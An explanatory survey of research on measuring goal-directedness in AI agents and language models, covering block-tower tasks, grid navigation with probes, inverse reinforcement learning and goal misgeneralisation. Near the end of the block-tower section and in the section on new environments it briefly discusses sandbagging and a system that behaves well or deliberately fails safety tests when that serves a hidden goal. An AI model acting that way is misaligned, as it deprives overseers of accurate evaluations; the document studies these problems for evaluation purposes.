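An earlier measure, from the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024), counts skill as part of goal-directedness. The report defines goal-directedness as the ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome, which takes both intention and competence. In one test, a model chose business decisions to maximise profit within a budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by exceeding the budget, while GPT-4o made less than one. The stronger model therefore looked more goal-directed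 partly because it made fewer errors. Including skill suits a report concerned with harmful goals, because an incompetent agent is less dangerous. But the measure can't show whether a model has skills that it fails to use.

### Building towers from blocks

The DeepMind researchers tested models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model types one action at a time, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and the program returns the result. Measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four by about 0.4 cm. The instructions mention the noise and set no limit on the number of measurements.

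There are four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
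| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In one Cognitive Effort run, the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm tall. The best division into two towers puts the tallest block on its own and the other two together, so the lower tower is 9.35 cm. Gemini 2.0 Flash found this by listing the possible divisions. In the two tasks that involve building such towers, each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the program has a 20 per cent chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

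To measure skill at estimating heights, the researchers asked each model for the height of a single block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them to 9.26 cm, and was 0.2 cm too low. The errors from many such runs go into the simulation of the rival, which works like this for Information Gathering:

1. Take the blocks from one of the model's actual runs, along with the height of the tower it built.
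2. For each block, draw an error at random from the model's recorded errors and add it to the true height.
3. Let the rival build a tower from the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the tower's true height.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record their combined height too.

Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.6 cm tall and the errors are −0.2, −0.6 and +0.3 cm. The estimates are then 8.8, 7.4 and 7.9 cm, so the rival picks the first and third blocks, which total 16.6 cm. The best pair totals 17.0 cm, and a random pair averages 16.4 cm. The researchers repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting. Each simulation uses blocks from a real run, so the rival has no advantage from being given taller blocks than the model.

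For the two-tower tasks, the simulation samples how many arrangements the model could list when asked repeatedly for another one, then generates that many at random. It adds the model's typical errors to each one's height, picks the one that looks best, and moves blocks to the wrong tower as often as the model did when selecting or building arrangements. In the Combined task, it also adds errors in the estimated heights.

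### What the models did

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They used 30 random seeds for each task and subtask.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference could be due to chance. Kwa puts both models above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent.

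The models often lost reward by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to report the height. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block can be. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it built a suboptimal arrangement without doing so. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in the bandit experiments.

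Taking fewer measurements per block can also be sensible. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and built the best tower. A block that is clearly too short to use doesn't need a precise measurement. The researchers accept that fewer measurements could be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not.

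In the Plan and Execute task, a model's goal-directedness score can differ from its performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers about as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, which lowered their scores.

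The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also compared this ranking with two simpler measures of persistence. In the first, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down partway through, and the model could either give up or start again. The heights the models reached gave a similar ranking, except among the Gemini models. The second measure was the number of readings a model took when estimating a single height. The median gave a similar ranking, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean showed much less of a pattern because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a large number of readings isn't always a sign of persistence.

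Encouragement had a moderate effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Information Gathering task. The model did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Encouragement doesn't teach the model anything about blocks, so the improvement shows that it hadn't been using all of its ability. Even with encouragement, its return remained far below the predicted return.

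### What the predicted rival leaves out

In the main experiment, the rival is only simulated, on the assumption that the model could carry out every part of a long task as well as it does each part alone. A long conversation might make a model less accurate, so the researchers tested this assumption with the three Gemini models. In one conversation, they asked the model for the height of each block and then asked it to build the tower. The models usually did better this way than when left to do the whole task by themselves, and often came close to the simulated results. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some of the longer conversations.

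This check comes close to running the rival strategy. It shows that these models could usually do the parts one after another, but the experimenter chose each step and asked for each height separately. An agent working alone has to divide up the task, keep track of its results and decide when an estimate is good enough. If it does this badly, it may lack a skill that the subtasks don't measure. The researchers read the models' transcripts and found that they nearly always took the right general approach. But on the three tasks with two towers, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

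The calculation also treats errors as independent. Suppose a model overestimates every block by 0.5 cm in one run and underestimates every block by 0.5 cm in the next. It would rank the blocks correctly in both runs, but a simulation that draws a separate error for each block would overestimate some and underestimate others in the same run, and would sometimes choose the wrong blocks. The predicted return would then be too low and the model's score too high. The prediction could also be too low for a model that generates the most promising arrangements first, because the simulation generates them at random.

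A commenter on Kwa's post asks how the method works for Information Gathering, which seems to have only one subtask. The simulation uses that subtask once for each block, then assumes the rival compares the estimates and stacks the blocks without error. A model that sometimes drops a block or misreads its own notes would therefore score lower on goal-directedness because of a lack of skill.

The measure depends most heavily on models making a full effort on the subtasks. A model might be able to average ten readings but always take one, both when estimating a single height and when building a tower. Its recorded errors would be large, so the rival would make the same large errors and earn no more than the model. The model would then score close to 1 despite never using its ability to average. The researchers assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, and the drop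 in measurements supports this. But the score can detect only a difference in effort between the parts and the whole. Kwa suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test, but a model that underperformed equally on the subtasks would not get a low score.

Scores can also be imprecise. With three blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair 16.25 cm. If the rival averages 16 cm, a one-millimetre change in the model's average moves its score by 0.1. The researchers also left out runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. This happened only occasionally, mostly with smaller models, but it could make those models look better than they are.

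The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. Kwa argues that the benchmark is already mostly saturated. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores over 95 per cent, it can barely show that a later model is more goal-directed. He also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts and whose overall result can be calculated from performance on those parts. The quality of a report, for example, depends on how well its parts fit together, and there is no obvious formula for predicting it from separate tests.

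### Unused ability and other goals

A score below 1 doesn't show why the model left some of its ability unused. The DeepMind researchers measure how fully a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. Taking ten readings of each of five blocks would require 50 steps. The block world doesn't penalise those steps, but the model's training may have, so stopping early could be a compromise between two goals. It could equally be a habit that serves no goal.

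Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually made more profit than GPT-3.5 Turbo in their business test, but did poorly when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values. They suggest that GPT-4o's training to be harmless may explain this. On a measure of how well it pursued profit, GPT-4o would get a low score for refusing those choices, even if it was using its abilities fully to follow a different rule.

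To tell whether a model is compromising between two goals or acting from habit, researchers could change which behaviour would serve the suspected second goal. They could, for example, let the model request 20 readings of a block in one action. If it had been stopping early to save steps, it should now use many more readings. If it still requests only one, a preference for short runs doesn't explain its behaviour. Other methods measure how well a candidate goal predicts what an agent does, instead of assuming that the agent pursues the goal in the prompt.

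### Finding the way through a grid

Another way to explain a mistake is to look inside the model for the false belief behind it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave the model a text map of a square grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, and it chose one step at a time. They prompted it to take as few steps as possible.

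Researchers compared the model's moves with those of A*, a search method that finds a shortest route. A* first explores the squares with the lowest sum of steps already taken and estimated steps remaining. The estimate here was the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Unlike the simulated rival in the block tasks, A* doesn't share the model's weaknesses, so the model could lose to it because it lacks skill.

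The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15 × 15 grids. It fell from 100 per cent on grids without obstacles to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Fewer moves count as correct in a maze, because there is usually only one best direction, whereas an open grid often has two. The model used its "low" reasoning setting because it could not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens. These results therefore don't show how well it could navigate with more computation.

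The model's performance depended on how hard the route was. Rotating or reflecting the grid, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and goal made no statistically significant difference.

### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

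In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on an identical grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

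The evidence that the key lowers success is weak. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points if the runs are independent. The share of moves on a shortest route was slightly higher with the key. Choosing the route with the key adds no steps when both routes are equally short. The detours in the grid without a door are better evidence of a conflict, because they use extra steps.

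The attraction could also come from the instructions. The prompt for these experiments explains that keys open doors and stresses that the model must pick up the key first. A model that gives too much weight to this advice might fetch a key even when there is no door. Researchers could test this by removing the explanation or by replacing the key with an object the prompt doesn't mention. If the model still went out of its way to collect keys but ignored other objects, an association from training would be the better explanation.

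### Mistakes that fit the model's own map

To find out what the model represented about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its internal activity just before it began reasoning. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. A probe built from a small neural network got about 70 per cent of squares right, while a linear probe did much worse. The neural network's maps were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the location it rated most likely was on average less than two squares from the true one.

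Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. Suppose the goal is directly to the agent's right, but the decoded map places it one row higher. Moving up is wrong on the true grid but is part of a shortest route on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were correct on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4 per cent in mazes to 88.4 per cent on grids with few obstacles. They conclude on their conference poster that imperfect beliefs explain many apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

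That figure needs a baseline, because some wrong moves will look right by chance on any inaccurate map. If two of the four directions are good, a random move has a 50% chance of being right. Researchers could randomly shift the true positions of the agent and goal by a square or two and count how many of the wrong moves would be right on the altered grids. If the decoded maps explained many more mistakes than the altered grids did, that would be good evidence that the decoded maps reflect what the model believed.

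Conversely, moves that were wrong on the decoded map were often right on the true grid, in 86.6 per cent of cases on 7 × 7 grids and 61.1 per cent on 15 × 15 grids. Combining these averages with the error rates gives a rough estimate of how many moves were right on only one of the two. On the smallest grids, about 8.6 per cent of all moves were right only on the true grid and 1.3 per cent only on the decoded map, so the model evidently had information about those grids that the probe missed. On the largest grids, both shares were about 13 per cent.

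Across all grids, the model's moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they considered three, five or ten possible positions instead, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But it is easier to find a position that fits almost any move when there are ten to choose from, so this improvement only weakly supports their explanation.

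The researchers also tested whether changing the model's internal activity would change its moves. They took activity from a run in which the agent or goal was somewhere else and copied it into the original run. Changing one layer at a time never altered the chosen move in 456 attempts. Changing every layer at once did, but only when the change was made at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. In the Sokoban experiments, changing the plan inside the network could redirect the agent, but here there is no comparable evidence that the model uses the particular map that the probe decodes.

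After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy in reading the map from its activity fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. The change may be partly due to where they measured the activity, since the model has often already chosen a move in its written reasoning by the time it finishes.

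### Grids covered in fog

Arghal and colleagues originally planned to use grids in which the agent had to discover the map. Fog covered each square until the agent came within three squares of it with a clear line of sight, and after that the square stayed visible. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to high didn't help, and neither did including its earlier reasoning in the conversation.

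GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends, though the researchers didn't see it walk into walls. Its reasoning was mostly about its current position, with little about past moves. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to exploring mazes. They left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the behaviour came from a lack of skill or a lack of goal-directedness.

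The method from the block experiments could help here, if researchers can divide exploration into parts. They could show GPT-5.1-Thinking one partly uncovered map at a time and ask which passages are dead ends, which squares it has already visited, and which unexplored area is nearest. They could then predict its score by simulating an explorer with the same error rates on these questions. If the model answered the questions well but still walked into known dead ends, it would be failing to use an ability it had. If it couldn't recognise the dead ends even when asked, its wandering would be weak evidence about its goals.

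## Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

If one strategy dominates another, the weaker one is not optimal for the reward used in the comparison. That is all dominance proves. It doesn't show what the weaker agent was pursuing, if anything. Suppose a delivery robot regularly takes 12 minutes over a trip that could take 10. There are three possible explanations:

- The robot has a different goal. It might be avoiding a noisy street, and its route could be the best one for that purpose.
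- The robot has the expected goal but limited means of pursuing it. It might not know about the shortcut, or might lack the time to work out a better route. It could even be bounded-optimal, as the looping Sokoban network might be.
- The robot has no goal. It might follow a fixed list of turns, and would drive the same way if nobody was waiting for the parcel.

These can also combine, since a robot might try to avoid the noisy street but do it badly. The next section covers coherence theorems, which bear on whether an agent that accepts a dominated strategy can have a goal at all.

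### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward is given and the task is to find a good policy.

The simplest version of this inference assumes that the observed policy is optimal, but this still leaves many possible rewards. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Ng and Russell (2000) looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. A constant reward gives a margin of zero, so this rule excludes it whenever another reward gives a positive margin.

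Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Other reward functions favour the same behaviour only in the observed task. If the parcel's destination is next to a charging station, a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels will take the same route as one whose goal is to charge its battery. Moving the charging station would make their routes differ, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing optimal behaviour in enough environments resolves this kind of ambiguity.

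An observer who assumes that a dominated policy must be optimal for some reward will always conclude that the agent has a different goal, and will never consider whether its limits or habits explain the behaviour.

If any reward is allowed, the assumption also rules out no deterministic policy, because a reward can penalise every action the policy doesn't take, as the first section described. We can exclude such rewards by letting the reward depend only on the states the agent visits. Some policies are then not uniquely best for any reward. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example with two neighbouring states, where the agent can stay in either one or move to the other. No reward on states makes it uniquely best to alternate between them forever. If one state has a higher reward, the agent should go there and stay. If the rewards are equal,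 staying is as good as alternating. Turner calls such a pattern of visits dominated, meaning that it is not uniquely best for any reward and discount factor. This differs from one policy dominating another on a given reward.

The result depends on which moves are available and on what counts as a state. If the agent can't stay in the state with the higher reward, alternating is the best way to keep returning to it. A guard who walks back and forth between two doors follows the pattern that Turner rules out, but may be trying not to leave either door unchecked for long. If the state includes the time since each door was last checked, a reward on states can make patrolling uniquely best. So when a pattern of visits fits no reward, the observer may have left something relevant out of the description of the state.

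### Allowing for random mistakes

A common way to allow for limits is to assume that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the noisy-choice model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a|s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the action value under the goal the observer has in mind, and the sum covers every available action b. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. A negative β means it favours worse actions.

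Suppose an agent chooses between two boxes and takes the left one 80 per cent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. The left box contains two more coins and one more gem than the right. If the agent wants only coins, each worth 1, then exp(2β) must equal 4, so β is about 0.69. If it wants only gems, each worth 1, then exp(β) must equal 4, so β is about 1.39. Both goals fit the choices perfectly, and comparing the two values of β doesn't show which goal the agent has, because β depends on the units of the reward.

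Another experiment can separate these goals. If one box has two extra coins and the other has one extra gem, the coin-lover should take the coins 80 per cent of the time and the gem-lover only 20 per cent. But no choice of boxes can separate an agent that wants coins with a β of 0.69 from one that wants to avoid coins with a β of −0.69, because the formula gives the same probabilities for both.

The model also handles repeated mistakes poorly. KataGo failed to defend its rings in game after game. Suppose that defending is worth 2 more than ignoring the danger and that β is 1. The probability of one mistake is then about 12 per cent, but the probability of ten independent mistakes in a row is less than one in a billion. The model would fit this behaviour much better if it assumed that KataGo preferred to lose the ring. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing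 that people's systematic errors lead to the same kind of wrong inference about their preferences.

Using the agent's own estimates of action values instead of the true ones could fix this. KataGo expected to win even when its ring of stones was in danger, so ignoring the danger was consistent with wanting to win. But this approach requires evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as its moves.

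### Separating goals from planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether behaviour alone can reveal both an agent's goal and its mistakes. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

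Every reward is provably compatible with every policy. A planner maps rewards to policies, and for any reward we can choose one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. More observation can't help identify the reward, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then give three combinations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

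| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | Zero for everything | The agent has no goal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | The agent pursues its goal perfectly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | The agent always does the worst thing for its goal |

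Any compatible planner and reward together determine the policy, so their description can't be much shorter than the policy's. Each combination in the table can be described using the policy and a few extra instructions, so its description is close to the shortest possible.

A sensible explanation probably takes longer to describe, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include such details. They argue informally that sensible explanations are longer, and state this as a conjecture.

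Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. For example, the same chess moves could come from a player who wants to win and plays well, or from one who wants to lose and is exceptionally bad at losing.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure length. In an artificial language, a single symbol could stand for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest number in a list.

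The proof also assumes that the observer sees only the policy. Researchers who study a neural network can also examine its weights, training record and value estimates. In the Sokoban network, changing the plan stored in memory changed the route, which is evidence against a planner that ignores everything and follows a fixed list. Researchers still need assumptions, though, because they have to decide which internal numbers count as a plan or a goal.

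### Adding assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that someone wanted one thing but did another by mistake. The assumptions don't have to specify the whole planner, and several researchers have tried limited ones.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model a few specific biases while inferring an agent's preferences. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent's preference between two delayed rewards can reverse as they get closer. Suppose an agent values a delayed reward at reward / (1 + delay), and is four steps from a reward of 5 and seven steps from a reward of 10. The smaller reward is worth 5/5 = 1 and the larger one 10/8 = 1.25, so the agent sets off for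 the larger one. When its route passes the smaller reward, that one is worth 5 and the larger one, still three steps away, is worth only 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent stops and takes the smaller reward.

If a shorter path led straight to the smaller reward, the agent's route is evidence that it did not prefer that reward all along. An observer who saw only the result might conclude that it did. But the inference from the route works only because the observer considers just a few kinds of planner. The observer has ruled out in advance, for example, an agent that always does the worst thing for its goal, which could have taken the same route.

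Other assumptions concern how far ahead the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Hula and colleagues, who infer each player's planning depth and impulsivity in simple economic games. Limited planning depth would explain why a robot takes a quick first turn into a long detour. A robot with this limit should avoid the detour when it starts close enough to foresee it.

Researchers could also study many networks whose goals they know, learn what mistakes those networks make, and apply this knowledge to a new network. This may be circular, because they would know only each network's training reward, which the network doesn't necessarily pursue.

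### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Another approach avoids asking which goal an agent really has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In a task where the agent sees the full situation, it works as follows:

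1. Choose a possible goal and work out what the noisy-choice model predicts for each β. (In tasks with several steps, the action values also allow for mistakes later on.)
2. Find the β that best predicts the agent's actions, judged by the average logarithm of the probability the model gave them.
3. Subtract the score of a model that treats all actions as equally likely, and add up the results for all decisions.

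MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also predicts 80 per cent, which gives

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options, while one that moves at random scores 0. An agent also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, because reliable failure also counts as evidence that the cheese matters.

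Random mistakes make an agent harder to predict, so they lower its score even if it is doing its best. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), the study with the block towers, uses skill-based scores that allow for such mistakes.

If the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The class must not include rewards for the actions themselves, or every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

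They tested the measure in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The task's reward was 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Some tests enlarged the goal to cover more squares. Others replaced a share of the agent's actions with random ones:

| Policy | Score for the task's reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
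| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.2 | 2.9 |

The search can miss the best goal, which explains why the goal it found scored below the task's reward in the first row. More policies do well at a broader goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

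The result with 10 per cent random actions is more troubling, because another goal scored more than ten times as high as the task's reward, even though the policy was optimal for that reward apart from its random actions. The noisy-choice model may be responsible. It assumes that serious mistakes are rare, but these random actions were just as likely next to the cliff as anywhere else. An observer who took the best-predicting goal for the real one would mistake random errors for evidence of a different goal.

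The measure also compares each goal only with random choice, so a robot that follows a fixed list of turns and always reaches its destination would get a high score for wanting to reach it. To test for this, an observer needs to compare the goal with an explanation that doesn't involve one. According to MacDermott and colleagues, *Agents and devices* (Laurent Orseau and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for estimating the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device".

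### Testing agents in new environments

Changing the environment can show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a habit that usually achieves it. Suppose a video game always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end will behave identically in training. Both may play perfectly, in which case no other strategy can outperform them. If someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, the second agent may run past it.

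*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. An agent can be optimal throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal, so a dominated strategy is not the only sign of a different goal, and often not the best one.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training affects what it pursues later. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 more went on to train on a second. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

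Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 kinds of object, including some with colours and shapes that had never appeared in training, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs. Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between two objects.

The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed, as in the noisy-choice model, that the probability of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is evidence that the agents did not act erratically outside training.

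Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents also kept some of their attraction to features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

To explain these effects, Brown and Young used a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the target's features until the target reaches a fixed total. In a simplified version, suppose that total is 4 and all features learn equally fast:

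| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is worth 2 because it is red, so it needs only 2 more, split between red and diamond. The agent then values the red diamond at 4 but the red cross at 5, so it would prefer its old target to its new one. If the second object had been a black diamond, the diamond shape would have gained 2.

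The full model lets features learn at different speeds and affect each other. It uses 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents in a larger set, some of which trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

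In a test with both objects, an agent that goes to the red cross would seem to have failed at its latest task, when it may be pursuing a goal left over from earlier training. But consistent scores don't prove that the agents represent goals. The networks might achieve them just by steering towards whichever shape produces the strongest visual response. To test this, researchers could put a wall across the direct path to the preferred object. An agent with a goal should find a way around, even if it has to move away from the object first, whereas one that simply steers towards the object would get stuck against the wall.

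Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. They suggest that the many similar combinations of objects partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. It remains to be tested whether language models carry goals over from one stage of training to the next in the same way.

A capable agent may also behave differently in a test than elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal could act as intended, or deliberately fail a safety test, when this serves its goal. If so, good behaviour in a new environment is weaker evidence that such an agent has the intended goal than it would be for the maze agents.

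### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Even if we know an agent's goal and the agent pursues it perfectly, its behaviour in one environment may not tell us what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for agents that choose whatever is best according to an internal model of cause and effect. The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the training environment, though its model may be wrong elsewhere.

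In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and blood pressure affects recovery. In training, 40 per cent of patients recover with A and 60 per cent with B, so the AI chooses B. Suppose new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40 per cent of the training patients had that level naturally, and of those, half recover with A and all with B.

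Nobody observed what would happen to the other 60 per cent at that blood pressure. The AI may believe that anything from none to all of them would recover. Its predicted recovery rates for the new patients can therefore lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Treatment | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

The AI might think B's recovery rate is higher than A's by as much as 0.8 or lower by as much as 0.4, so its past behaviour is consistent with choosing either treatment. If 90 per cent of training patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, A's overall recovery rate could be at most 0.55 and B's would be at least 0.9. We could then predict that the AI would choose B.

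Bellot and colleagues show that observing the agent in several environments can narrow these ranges. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure will change but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

Prediction is harder still if the agent has limited precision or a different goal. An agent with limited precision may ignore small differences. If it responds only to differences above 0.4, we can no longer predict its choice in the case where B leads by at least 0.35. The AI might also have learned a substitute for recovery, such as its own idea of health. Suppose we know only that this substitute agrees with real recovery in at least 90 per cent of the cases where a patient recovers. In the original example, B could then be worse by up to 0.64, instead of 0.4, when judged by the substitute. If we know nothing about how the substitute relates to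 recovery, we can learn nothing about the AI's choice from its past behaviour.

A surprising choice in a new environment can therefore come from either a false belief or a different goal. The agent that runs past the coin might want the coin but expect to find it at the end of the level. Its behaviour there could help distinguish the two. An agent that wanted the coin should turn back and look for it, while one that wanted to reach the end should stop. If it keeps pushing against the wall on the right, a habit of moving right becomes more likely.

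### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises both inferring goals from behaviour and looking for them inside a model. According to Arghal and colleagues, one of its objections is that behavioural methods fail when goals are coarse or underspecified. The paper proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents.

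In the cliff experiment, the same route fitted both the goal of reaching any of four squares and the goal of reaching only the nearest ones, and the score depended on which goals MacDermott and colleagues considered. They accept that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and say a low score may only mean that the observer failed to measure what the agent was pursuing.

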